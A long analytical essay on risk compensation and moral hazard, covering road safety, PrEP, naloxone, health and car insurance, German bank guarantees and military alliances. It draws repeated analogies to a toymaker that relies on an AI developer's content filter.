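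Cohen and Einav's results rule out Peltzman's full offset but not a modest one. In their linear model, for every 52 occupants saved by wider belt use, the best estimate is 7 extra deaths outside cars, with a margin of error from 7 fewer to 21 more. That would be an offset of about 13 per cent, and at most about 40 per cent, though the estimate is not statistically significant. (These figures are calculated here from their coefficients and treat the occupant estimate as exact.) Their logarithmic model puts the effect on people outside cars slightly below zero.

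In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav also found that deaths outside cars rose by about 8 per cent in states that let police stop drivers merely for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), a result they could not explain. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the study and added 22 years of data, after which that increase was no longer statistically significant. They found that primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent and that, in most versions, the laws had no detectable effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from weak to primary enforcement.

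The laws still saved fewer lives than a simple calculation predicts. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a given crash by 40 to 50 per cent, and Cohen and Einav found that primary enforcement raises belt use by about 22 percentage points. If use rises from 30 to 52 per cent and nobody drives differently, occupant deaths should fall by about 11 per cent, but they fell by only 5 to 9 per cent. Part of the gap is probably due to selection rather than risk compensation. Among people who had not been wearing belts, those who obey a new law tend to be more cautious and crash less often than those who ignore it.

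Studies that observed drivers directly give mixed results. When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 per cent, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law, according to Akarinohon's *Risk homeostasis*. Researchers who observed speeds, following distances and turns in both provinces found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers had begun taking more risks. But ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which committed non-wearers drove faster, followed more closely and braked later when they wore belts at the experimenter's request. The two results are compatible if compensation is strongest in people who resist belts, or in the first hours of wearing one.

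### Racing drivers and taxi drivers

NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, offers better data than public roads because officials record every crash. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly as changes to the cars made crashes less dangerous. Pope and Tollison (2010) concluded that a head and neck restraint, which NASCAR made compulsory in 2001, had "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while the number of accidents per race went up (quoted by Econlib).

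The drivers compensated but lost hardly any of the protection. Suppose a device prevents a share *e* of serious crash injuries, and drivers respond by crashing a proportion *r* more often. The expected benefit is *e*, and the extra crashes reduce it by (1 − *e*)·*r*, so the offset, or the share of the benefit lost, is (1 − *e*)·*r*/*e*. If a restraint prevents 90 per cent of injuries and crashes rise by 20 per cent, the offset is only about 2 per cent, because the restraint also prevents most injuries in the extra crashes. With a belt that prevents 45 per cent of deaths, drivers would have to crash 82 per cent more often to lose all of their own benefit.

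Seat belts don't protect pedestrians. If wearing belts leads drivers to crash 20 per cent more often, and the extra crashes resemble the old ones, pedestrians suffer 20 per cent more harm. Researchers therefore look for evidence of risk compensation in pedestrian deaths and injuries.

Unlike seat belts, which make crashes less harmful, better brakes help prevent them, so a driver can offset the whole improvement by going faster or leaving a shorter gap. Gibson and Crooks predicted this in 1938, writing that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer" because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance.

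A taxi company in Munich later tested the idea with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Half of its cabs had them, and those cabs crashed about as often as the rest, so the offset in crashes was roughly 100 per cent. Observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and kept less well to their lanes. The trial covered only one fleet in one city, and the drivers were professionals. Akarinohon mentions a 2004 study that found 18 per cent fewer crashes between vehicles with anti-lock brakes but 35 per cent more in which a car ran off the road, a pattern that could come from bolder driving or from how the brakes behave.

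### Protection against HIV and overdose

HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Doctors worried that those who took it would stop using condoms. An ordinary placebo trial cannot test this, because participants do not know whether they are protected and both groups have the same reason to be cautious. In the British PROUD trial (2016), 544 men at high risk therefore knew whether they were getting the drug. Half received it at once and the other half a year later. During that year, three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that waited. The two groups did not differ significantly in other sexually transmitted infections.

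Longer use outside such trials does seem to change behaviour. Traeger and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of men who have sex with men and knew they were taking PrEP, and found that the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59 per cent higher after they started. Clinics test PrEP users often and find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the true rise may be smaller. As with the NASCAR restraint, PrEP keeps most of its benefit against the harm it was designed to prevent, HIV, and the added harm comes from infections it does not prevent.

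Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, has caused a fiercer dispute. From the early 2000s, American states passed laws that made it easier for drug users, relatives and friends to obtain it. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, compared places before and after their state's law. They reported more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, no overall fall in deaths, and 14 per cent more deaths in the Midwest. If this happened because users took more opioids when a friend could revive them, risk compensation would have offset 100 per cent or more of naloxone's benefit.

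Rees and colleagues (2017) also used the timing of state laws, but found 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid deaths. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by strength. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, fatal overdoses fell by about a third from the third year on, while weaker laws had no comparable effect. A law that leaves naloxone hard to get can't save many lives or make users feel much safer, so we can learn little about the drug from an average over all the laws.

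Two further facts make Doleac and Mukherjee's result hard to interpret. Many states passed their laws while fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, was spreading through the drug supply and reaching regions at different times. It could have raised deaths in the Midwest regardless of the laws. A rise in emergency visits can also be a sign of success, because someone revived by a friend may go to hospital instead of dying. The rise in theft is harder to explain that way. Given these studies, a large offset remains possible in some places, but the finding that strong laws save lives rests on a better description of what the laws did.

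### Wilde's fixed target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in return for the benefits of risky behaviour. They keep comparing the risk they perceive with that target, and if driving feels less risky, they speed up until the two match. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes the accident rate per hour on the road as the result of this adjustment. Better cars, roads or laws would then make people safer only until they noticed the change. A lasting gain would require lowering the target itself, for example by rewarding drivers for a year without an accident.

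Wilde's followers often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply at once, then returned to their old rate within about a year as drivers got used to the new side. The episode is good evidence that people drive more carefully when a road frightens them. It doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because anyone who weighs danger against speed would also slow down in a strange situation and then relax.

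The belt laws are a better test, and the evidence from them goes against Wilde's theory. If drivers had taken more risks as they noticed the extra safety, the laws' benefit should have faded. Anderson and colleagues followed states year by year and found that occupant deaths were about 5 per cent lower in the year a primary law took effect and about 8 or 9 per cent lower four or more years later. In one of their two methods, the gain grew steadily.

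Wilde could reply that he meant risk per hour, while the researchers counted deaths per mile. But if deaths per mile fell by 8 per cent, drivers would have to go about 9 per cent faster to keep deaths per hour the same, and the drivers in Newfoundland did not speed up at all. Perhaps drivers kept their total losses constant by having more minor crashes, but then safety measures could still save thousands of lives without changing the target.

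Nobody has found a way to measure a person's target risk independently of their behavior, so when a safety measure works, a defender of the theory can always say that the target must have dropped. Peltzman's weaker theory needs no such target. In his Econlib article, the economist Henderson compares it to the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not necessarily enough to spend as much as before.

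### Four factors that predict compensation

Full offset is rare, then, but the size of the response still differs widely between a belt and a brake. Hedlund proposed four factors to explain why. Vrolix sets them out as rules of thumb:

- **Visibility:** people do not compensate for a measure they don't notice.
- **Effect:** they do not compensate for one that leaves them unaffected, either in how the task feels or in how dangerous it seems.
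- **Motivation:** they do not compensate if they have nothing to gain by behaving differently.
- **Control:** they do not compensate if someone tightly controls what they do.

The Munich cab drivers fit all four. Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk* points out that they knew their cars well enough to feel the difference in the brakes, and that cab drivers have good reason to finish trips faster. Someone out for a Sunday drive has little use for a shorter stopping distance. The cab drivers could also choose their own speed, since nobody in the cab was enforcing one.

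Lund and O'Neill (1986) argued that the crucial difference between seat belts and better brakes is that belts change very little about driving, though both are equally visible. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes whenever they press the pedal and learn that they can brake later, but they learn nothing about a belt or an airbag until they crash. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) found that drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags.

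Racing drivers are an exception to this pattern, because a neck restraint gives no feedback before a crash either. The reason is probably their motive. A place in a race is worth a great deal, and a driver who has just watched a colleague walk away from a wreck doesn't need to feel the device working. Someone on PrEP knows he is taking it, has an obvious reason to stop using condoms, and has nobody supervising his sex life. Naloxone laws give less reason to expect riskier behavior, since many drug users may never have heard that their state changed its rules, and addiction gives them a motive to take opioids whether or not an antidote is nearby.

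This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who already knows the results can adjust the scores to match. The comparison of brakes with airbags is more persuasive, because Lund and O'Neill had made the argument before Sagberg's group tested it.

### From drivers to firms

The taxi fleet and the racing team are the closest these studies come to a company. People in both earn money by going faster, and both show clear risk compensation. A toymaker that rents an AI model also competes on speed and features, so on Hedlund's third factor, motivation, it is more like the cab driver than the family on holiday.

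The toymaker would also notice a new filter. Its engineers read the developer's announcements and run the bear through test conversations, and they learn from each test that no longer produces a bad answer, as a driver learns about his brakes from each stop. A promise to pay the toymaker's legal bills is more like an airbag, since nothing happens until there is a claim. But firms, unlike most drivers, include such promises in their budgets before anything goes wrong. The lack of feedback that seems to keep drivers careful when they have airbags may therefore do little to keep a company careful when it has an indemnity.

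A driver who takes more risks because he wears a seat belt also endangers himself, which limits how far he will go. A toymaker that adds an adult voice or sells to younger children because it trusts the filter puts the extra risk on the children. The filter protects them from some of that risk, whereas a seat belt does not protect pedestrians. But it does not prevent harms outside its scope, such as a child growing too attached to the bear, and against those harms the children are as unprotected as pedestrians.

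Firms also have more control over conduct than a highway department, which can't watch each driver. An employer can set rules, inspect and dismiss workers. But Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) warn that protective devices and rules can give workers a false sense of security, and that employers need to do more than supply them. Wilde reports on two American mines that paid workers for avoiding accidents, in studies that covered 11 and 12 years. Working days lost to accidents fell to about 11 per cent of their former level at one mine and 2 per cent at the other, and in every year the savings were at least 13 times the cost. Some of that drop may be injuries that workers didn't report, since the scheme rewarded a low count. If even half of the improvement was real, a firm's own incentives can change its workers' conduct much more than any belt law changed drivers' conduct.

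Averages over millions of drivers also hide extreme cases, which matter more among companies. A reckless driver who compensates twice as much as everyone else hardly changes a national death rate. If the largest toymaker in a market does the same, a single decision makes its whole line of toys less safe, and its smaller rivals' caution does not protect the children who own those toys.

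## What do insurance, bank guarantees and bailouts do to those they cover?

Insurance and guarantees mostly pay for losses instead of preventing them, so they can be expected to create moral hazard in the people and banks they cover. The evidence is strong for patients, who use more medical care when an insurer pays, fairly good for banks that expect a rescue, and weaker for drivers. But a guarantee can also make a bank worth more to its owners, which gives them a reason to protect it.

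### Patients

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran its Health Insurance Experiment between 1974 and 1982. It randomly assigned about 2,750 families to different insurance plans. Some families received free care. Most of the others paid 25, 50 or 95 per cent of each bill until they reached a yearly cap, which depended on their income and never exceeded $1,000. Random assignment kept sicker people from choosing the more generous plans, as they can in an ordinary insurance market.

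Manning, Newhouse and colleagues (1987) found that people with free care spent about 45 per cent more on medical services than people on the 95 per cent plan. The plan mainly affected whether people went to a doctor at all. The cost of treating those who went differed much less between plans.

The experiment measured how much care people used after falling ill, which is ex post moral hazard. The researchers also recorded smoking and weight, and found no clear sign that free care made people neglect their health. This is weak evidence about carelessness in general, because every plan capped the family's bills, so nobody in the experiment was uninsured. Free care also doesn't make a heart attack less painful, so people still had a reason to look after their health.

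Families could also decline to join, or drop out later. According to Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013), about 88 per cent of the people offered free care completed the experiment, compared with about 63 per cent of those offered the 95 per cent plan. If people who expected large bills were more likely to turn down the 95 per cent plan, part of the 45 per cent gap comes from differences in who took part. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

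### Drivers

Car insurance is closer to the toymaker's situation, because liability cover pays for harm the driver does to others. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) examines whether drivers who gain such cover kill more people. It uses data for the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most states made insurance compulsory.

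Comparing road deaths directly with the share of drivers insured would mislead, since drivers may buy insurance because their roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used only the changes in insurance caused by the new laws, a method Cohen also used with Einav to study seat belts. In Cohen and Dehejia's 2003 working paper, compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Each one-point fall was associated with about 2 per cent more road deaths.

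That is a very large effect. If the one per cent of drivers who switched had been average, they would have caused about one per cent of deaths, and to add another 2 per cent they would have had to become three times as deadly after buying a policy. The uninsured may be worse drivers than average, which would make the required change smaller, but even a group that caused 2 per cent of deaths would have had to cause twice as many. Many of the uninsured also had few assets, so a lawsuit could not have taken much from them. Insurance should therefore have changed their care only slightly, as with the toymaker that has little capital.

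The laws' own effect on deaths is also unclear. Cohen and Dehejia's estimates include a small fall and a small rise, neither statistically significant. After allowing for how states enforced the laws, they found a significant rise, which the enforcement measures partly or wholly offset. They suggest that newly insured drivers became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, became more careful. They may be right, but an estimate that relies on the laws can't be much more reliable than the evidence that the laws changed deaths. The 2 per cent figure is better evidence that there is some moral hazard than of how much there is.

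Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Traditionally, a driver who caused an accident through negligence had to pay the victim. Under no-fault, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and victims can sue only when the injury or the cost passes a threshold. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two laws. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory, and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised deaths by about 6 per cent.

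Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault insurance raised or lowered traffic deaths. In 1982, Landes found more deaths under no-fault. In 1986, Zador and Lund repeated her analysis on a longer run of data and found fewer, and two other groups found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia's comparison is better than the earlier ones, but it rests on a minority of states. If their estimate is right, shielding people from lawsuits reduces care even when they could be hurt in the same accident. A toymaker's managers are not the ones a dangerous toy would hurt, so they have even less reason than a driver to stay careful for their own sake.

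### Why a guarantee can push a bank either way

Most of the money a bank lends belongs to other people. With deposit insurance, a state or an industry fund promises to repay depositors if the bank fails, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear a bad rumour. Such a rush, called a bank run, can bring down even a sound bank.

Deposit insurance may lead depositors to stop caring what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank has 100 in assets, of which 8 belongs to its owners and 92 to depositors. It can make a bet that gains 20 or loses 20 with equal probability. If the bet succeeds, the owners gain 20. If it fails, they lose their 8 and the deposit insurer covers the remaining 12. The bet's average gain is zero, but the owners gain 6 on average and the insurer loses 6. Without insurance, alert depositors would demand higher interest for the risk, and the bet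 would no longer be profitable for the owners. Economists call this pressure from creditors market discipline.

The owners also stand to lose the bank's future business. If a failed bank closes and its future profits are worth 10, a failed bet costs the owners 18, still less than the 20 they could win. If the future profits are worth 15, it costs them 23 and they refuse the bet. Economists call the value of staying in business the charter value or franchise value. Keeley (1990) argued that it had once kept American banks cautious, and that they took more risk as growing competition reduced it. Among large banks, he found that those with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

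A guarantee lets a bank borrow more cheaply, which raises its future profits. If depositors were never monitoring the bank, the guarantee removes no restraint, and raising the value of the business from 10 to 15 makes a bank that would have gambled act carefully. But if depositors were watching closely, the guarantee may remove the only thing that stopped the bank from gambling.

A bailout also changes the calculation, because it lets the bank survive. Suppose the owners of the bank with future profits of 15 still lose their 8 in a failure, but have a 50% chance of a rescue that lets them keep the business. The expected cost of a failed bet falls from 23 to 15.5, so the owners take the bet. In general, the deterrent from future business is (1 − *π*)·*V*, where *π* is the chance of a rescue and *V* the value of the business. A guarantee raises both *π* and *V*, so in theory the deterrent could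 grow or shrink.

Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003) showed how a state could protect banks without encouraging recklessness. If it commits in advance to rescue banks only in a general economic crisis, which no single bank causes, a bank gains little extra protection by being reckless. The commitment also makes every bank's future more valuable, so banks may take less risk. However, it is difficult to distinguish banks that failed because of the crisis from those that would have failed anyway.

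### Countries with deposit insurance and banks that expect rescue

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance. The link was stronger where governments had freed interest rates, where institutions were weak and where the insurance covered more. This fits moral hazard, since an insured bank can take more risk when it has more freedom and less supervision. But a country may introduce deposit insurance because its banks are already shaky, and countries that adopt it differ from the rest in many other ways.

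Deposit insurance is also little guide to whether a bank expects to be rescued itself. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tried to measure that expectation for German banks from 1995 to 2006. Comparing rescued banks with the rest would not measure it, because every rescued bank was in trouble, some from taking too much risk and others from bad luck.

Dam and Koetter describe their two-step method in a 2011 working paper. First, they looked at banks in distress, meaning those the authorities judged unable to survive without support, and estimated what made a capital injection more likely than a forced merger. They used regional politics, past rescues, the local banking market and traits of the supervisors as predictors, assuming that none of these directly affects how much risk a bank takes. They then used these estimates to calculate the expected chance of rescue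 for every bank, including healthy ones, and tested whether banks with a higher chance fell into distress more often. The sample covered all 3,517 German banks. On average, 8 per cent were in distress in a given year, and about three quarters of those received capital.

In the published article, raising the expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a bank with poor prospects of help and one with good prospects, raised the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent (6.2 to 9.9 in the working paper). That is a relative increase of more than 40 per cent, although most banks stay out of trouble whatever they expect.

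The working paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of the offset. Each extra percentage point in the chance of rescue adds 0.072 points to the rate of distress. In an average year, 8 per cent of banks are in distress and 1.9 per cent disappear through forced mergers. If the chance of rescue rises by ten points and banks do not respond, the share that disappears falls to 1.1 per cent. If they do respond, it falls to 1.2 per cent, so the response cancels about 12 per cent of the reduction. But the share of banks rescued rises from 6.1 to 7.5 per cent, rather than to 6.9 per cent, and the insurance fund pays for the difference. (These figures are calculated here and assume that the effect is the same at every level.) As with the toymaker whose developer pays its losses, the protected party keeps most of the benefit and the protector pays more.

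The weak point in Dam and Koetter's study is the assumption that politics affects a bank's risk only through the expectation of rescue. German savings banks belong to local governments, and Dinç (2005) found that government-owned banks lend more than private ones in election years. If politicians influence both a bank's lending and its chance of rescue, some of the extra distress comes from politics rather than from the expectation of help. The data also count rescue as distress, so a region whose officials step in early may appear to have riskier banks. Dam and Koetter found similar results with other measures of risk, which answers the objection about counting rescues better than the one about politics.

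They also checked whether supervisors could reduce the extra risk-taking. Action aimed at a bank's managers, such as dismissal, reduced it, and penalties reduced it less. Warnings had no noticeable effect. This suggests that the people who decide a bank's level of risk care most about consequences that affect them personally.

### What happened when Germany withdrew a guarantee

Governments usually guarantee banks during a crisis, so if the banks then make bad loans or lose money, it is hard to tell whether the guarantee or the crisis was responsible. This problem does not arise when outsiders remove a guarantee in calm times for reasons unrelated to the banks' health. The best-known case is in Germany.

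Until 2001, German governments guaranteed the debts of two kinds of public bank: about 450 local savings banks, and the Landesbanken, much larger regional banks that the savings banks partly own. Private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantee was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end it. Existing debts stayed covered, as did new debts issued up to July 2005 that fell due by the end of 2015.

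Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, followed 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006 and compared them with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They measured the risk of the savings banks' business borrowers with a Z-score, which combines five ratios from a firm's accounts, such as profits to assets, into a number that is higher for safer firms. The accounts came from the borrowers, so a bank could not make its loans look safer by revising its own ratings.

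In a 2010 working paper covering 87,702 borrowers, the average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.5 per cent after 2001, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, even though they were safer. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become choosier about new ones. The banks with the riskiest borrowers before 2001 changed most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged risky lending.

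The other banks became riskier over the same period, so Germany's 2002 recession does not seem to have made banks more cautious in general. On a logarithmic measure of distance from insolvency, where higher values are safer, savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68 while the comparison group fell from 4.26 to 3.62. The savings banks had started out riskier and ended up about as safe as the others. Gropp and colleagues could not check whether the two groups had followed parallel trends on this measure beforehand, because each figure needs several years of data. They could check earlier trends among the savings banks' borrowers, and these were the same for riskier and safer savings banks.

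They attribute part of the change to market discipline, because the interest premium on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement, while the premium on other banks' bonds did not rise. The rise is puzzling, since these bonds already existed and the agreement kept existing debts under the guarantee. Investors may have misunderstood the agreement or doubted that it would hold. The rise was also small, and the shift in lending is stronger evidence.

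### The same withdrawal, the opposite result

Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) found in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* that losing the guarantee made the Landesbanken take more risk. They examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, most of them made jointly by several banks. Before July 2001, Landesbanken and other banks lent to similarly risky firms at similar rates. Afterwards, the Z-score of the Landesbanken's borrowers fell by about 0.5 relative to other banks' borrowers (a lower score means a riskier borrower), and the Landesbanken charged them about half a percentage point less.

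Charter value and the transition period together explain this. The Landesbanken raised much of their money on bond markets and had to expect far higher borrowing costs after 2005, so their future business lost value as soon as the agreement was announced. But their creditors remained protected for four more years and had no new reason to watch the banks. The owners of the imaginary bank above would behave the same way if their future profits dropped from 15 to 10 while depositors stayed insured. The Landesbanken also issued large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could. By 2006, seven of them sponsored 8.4 per cent of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that often financed American mortgages.

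The Landesbanken with the most to lose from the end of the guarantee changed their lending most. Fischer and colleagues sorted the banks by how far rating agencies downgraded them in 2005, when the guarantee ended. After 2001, the banks later downgraded most lent to riskier firms than the rest did, with Z-scores 0.39 lower, and charged about half a percentage point less interest, though the two groups had been alike before. This is the strongest evidence for the charter-value effect in a case where it can be separated from market discipline, but it comes from only eight banks.

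The contrast with the savings banks is partly understandable, because they got about 60 per cent of their funding from customers' deposits, which a separate scheme continued to insure. They therefore lost less future value when the guarantee ended and had less reason to take more risk. Gropp and colleagues also found riskier lending where savings banks faced more competition, which fits Keeley's argument that banks with less valuable businesses take more risk.

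But researchers also disagree about the savings banks. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the Landesbanken passed their higher costs on to savings banks, which reduced the value of the savings banks' business and led them to take more risk. If so, savings banks tied to the most heavily downgraded Landesbanken should have had the riskiest borrowers, but Gropp and colleagues found that their borrowers were somewhat safer. The two findings cannot both be true of the average savings bank, and the question remains open.

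Withdrawing a guarantee is the cleanest test of whether it affects conduct, because the banks' own condition did not cause the change. It is a less clean test of moral hazard, because it removes both the protection and the profits that came with it. The German case is also evidence against long notice periods, since for four years the Landesbanken had cheap guaranteed money and a business whose most profitable years had passed.

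A toymaker that rents a well-protected AI model has a similar mixture of incentives. A good filter may make its toy bear more profitable, which gives the company more to lose from a scandal. But if the developer announces that it will drop the filter in a year, the toymaker has a reason to sell as many bears as it can before then.

### Help that nobody promised

People can count on protection that nobody has offered them. The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975, using the example of a charitable donor and a recipient who can choose whether to work. If the donor will help either way, the recipient may as well not work. The donor would prefer that the recipient worked, but would still rather help than let the recipient starve.

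The same thing can happen between a government and a bank. Suppose a crisis is coming, and the bank can survive it by building a reserve at a cost of 10. Without the reserve, it will fail unless the government pays 30. A failure costs the bank 50 and the government 80 in lost jobs, lost savings and angry voters.

| | Government rescues a failing bank | Government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank builds a reserve | Government 0, bank −10 | Government 0, bank −10 |
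| Bank builds no reserve | Government −30, bank 0 | Government −80, bank −50 |

Once the crisis arrives and the bank has no reserve, the government is better off paying 30 than losing 80. The bank can predict this, so it builds no reserve, and together they lose 30 when a reserve would have cost only 10. The government could avoid this by refusing to pay, but if it says it will refuse, the bank has no reason to believe it.

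Even without a credible refusal to rescue it, a bank may prepare for a crisis if it doubts that it will be rescued. If the bank is certain that the crisis will come, it builds the reserve as long as it puts the chance of rescue below 80 per cent. If the crisis has only an even chance of happening, the bank builds the reserve only if it puts the chance of rescue below 60 per cent. So the rarer the crisis, the less likely rescue has to seem for a bank to go unprepared.

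Dam and Koetter's model of German supervision works the same way. A regulator can't credibly announce how often it will rescue banks, because it will save a bank that is too big to fail whatever it announced. It also can't limit a bank to, say, two rescues, because when the third crisis comes, another rescue is still the better choice. It can only leave banks uncertain about which of them it would save.

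Rescues reduce uncertainty about whether governments will step in. In March 2008, American authorities arranged the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns. Hett and Schmidt tested whether investors still acted as if they could lose money on a firm's debt if the firm got into trouble. They found that this market discipline weakened after the Bear Stearns rescue and almost vanished after Lehman Brothers failed that September. The effect was strongest for investment banks and large financial firms, and there was no comparable effect for companies outside finance. The damage from Lehman's collapse led governments to rescue many other banks, and investors probably concluded that governments would not let another large one fail.

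The German withdrawal had the same limit. The agreement ended the explicit guarantee for the Landesbanken, but state governments still owned them. Fischer and colleagues note that the authorities later treated them as too important to fail. Gropp and colleagues thought savings banks provided a better test because they were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, and nobody would expect a government to save one at any cost.

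In the payoff table, the outcome depends on how much the protector would lose by refusing to help. An AI developer that drops a small toymaker loses one customer, so the toymaker has little reason to expect leniency. OpenAI did suspend FoloToy after the reports about Kumma. If a company's product reaches millions of people through the same developer, cutting it off would cost the developer revenue and leave those users without service. Even without a promise, such a company might reasonably expect the developer to rush out a fix instead, and so might put off work on its own defences.

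## Do security guarantees make protected states and groups reckless?

States with powerful allies tend to spend less on their own defence, but ordinary defensive treaties do not seem to make them start more conflicts. The strongest evidence that expected protection encourages risk comes from Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, where leaders of threatened groups counted on foreign intervention that no treaty promised them. Scholars still disagree about how to interpret those two wars.

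A military guarantee is harder to study than deposit insurance, which leaves a record of what the insurer paid after each loss. A state promises to defend an ally in the hope of preventing an attack, and if no attack comes, nobody can be sure that the promise was the reason.

### Entrapment and abandonment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, a 1984 paper by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes the choice a state faces when its ally gets into a quarrel. If the state supports the ally firmly, the ally may become stubborn or provocative and drag it into an unwanted war. If the state holds back, the ally may conclude that the promise of support is worthless and leave the alliance or make terms with the enemy. Snyder called the first danger entrapment and the second abandonment, and reducing one tends to increase the other. He thought the dilemma was worse when there were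 several great powers, as in Europe between 1904 and 1914, than in the Cold War, when allies had few other partners to turn to.

The same security guarantee can both prevent war and cause it, as a simple example shows. Suppose a small state borders a stronger rival, and each has a border province that it values at 20 and the other values at 10. A war over either province would do damage worth 15 to the small state and 8 to the rival, and each side would have an even chance of winning. If the rival demands the small state's province, fighting would save an average of 10 in value but do 15 in damage, so the small state gives the province up.

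Now an ally promises to bear 12 of the 15. The small state's own losses from fighting fall to 3, so it will resist an attack. The rival then leaves it alone, because an even chance of taking a province worth 10 does not justify war losses of 8. But the small state is now also willing to demand the rival's province, since an even chance of gaining 10 outweighs a loss of 3. The rival will fight to keep a province it values at 20, so war follows, and the ally bears most of the small state's losses.

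This is moral hazard, but the first half of the example shows why a protector may want some of it. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that aggressors may leave a state alone because its ally's support makes it more willing to fight. A protected state that stayed as timid as before would deter nobody. The toymaker's carelessness has no similar benefit, because it doesn't make anyone else behave better.

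The usual example of entrapment is Austria-Hungary in 1914. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says the German alliance and German encouragement led Austria-Hungary to think it could safely make humiliating demands of Serbia, although Russia backed Serbia. This is a poor example of moral hazard because Germany urged its ally on, whereas an insurer might merely fail to notice what the insured is doing.

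### Spending less on defence

A protected state can also respond by doing less to defend itself, an effect called crowding out. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why this should happen even among friendly states. They treated defence as a public good, meaning that one ally's tanks also deter attacks on the others. If each country considers only its own interest, the alliance will spend too little in total, and the larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

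For example, suppose an alliance has one large member and four small ones, and that when it spends *X* billion dollars on defence, another dollar is worth 60/*X* dollars to the large member and 10/*X* to each small one. The large member keeps spending until 60/*X* equals 1, which happens at 60 billion. Another dollar is then worth only 17 cents to a small member, so the small members spend nothing. The five together would gain from spending up to 100 billion. The large member pays for all the defence but receives 60 per cent of the benefit.

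Olson and Zeckhauser found the pattern in data from NATO and the United Nations. Later research found little sign of it in NATO from the late 1960s to 2002, but found that it then reappeared. One likely reason for the gap is that countries also use their armies for purposes their allies don't share, such as guarding their own borders or fighting in their colonies, and governments pay for those whatever their allies do.

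Their theory covers every member of an alliance, including the strongest, so it is broader than a theory of protection. Neil Narang studied guarantees more directly in a working paper on states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons. Some of these states belong to alliances that spell out exactly when the obligation applies and have joint military institutions to back it. These states spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue their own nuclear weapons, as crowding out predicts. But nuclear powers may give their clearest promises to allies that already felt fairly safe and would have spent less anyway.

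With security guarantees, the protector often wants the protected party to do less to defend itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) argues that American guarantees, including the stationing of nuclear weapons with allies, were crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from building their own. It says the guarantees also had drawbacks, because they encouraged the United States to plan strikes on enemy nuclear forces and led allies to object to any American promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Allies that went without their own bombs were doing less to defend themselves because they were protected, but most other countries were glad they did.

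A stronger guarantee does not always reduce an ally's defense effort. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that protected states may respond to a believable nuclear promise by distancing themselves from the protector or building up their own forces. This makes sense if they themselves fear entrapment, since a nuclear war to defend a small ally would probably be fought on its territory.

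### European budgets in 2025 and 2026

If guarantees crowd out defence spending, a weaker guarantee should bring some of it back. Recent events in Europe offer a rough test of this. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that the second Trump administration's policies have made allies palpably anxious that the United States might withdraw its nuclear protection. Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, finds that allies want reassurance more than at any time since the Cold War, while the United States may be growing less enthusiastic about giving it.

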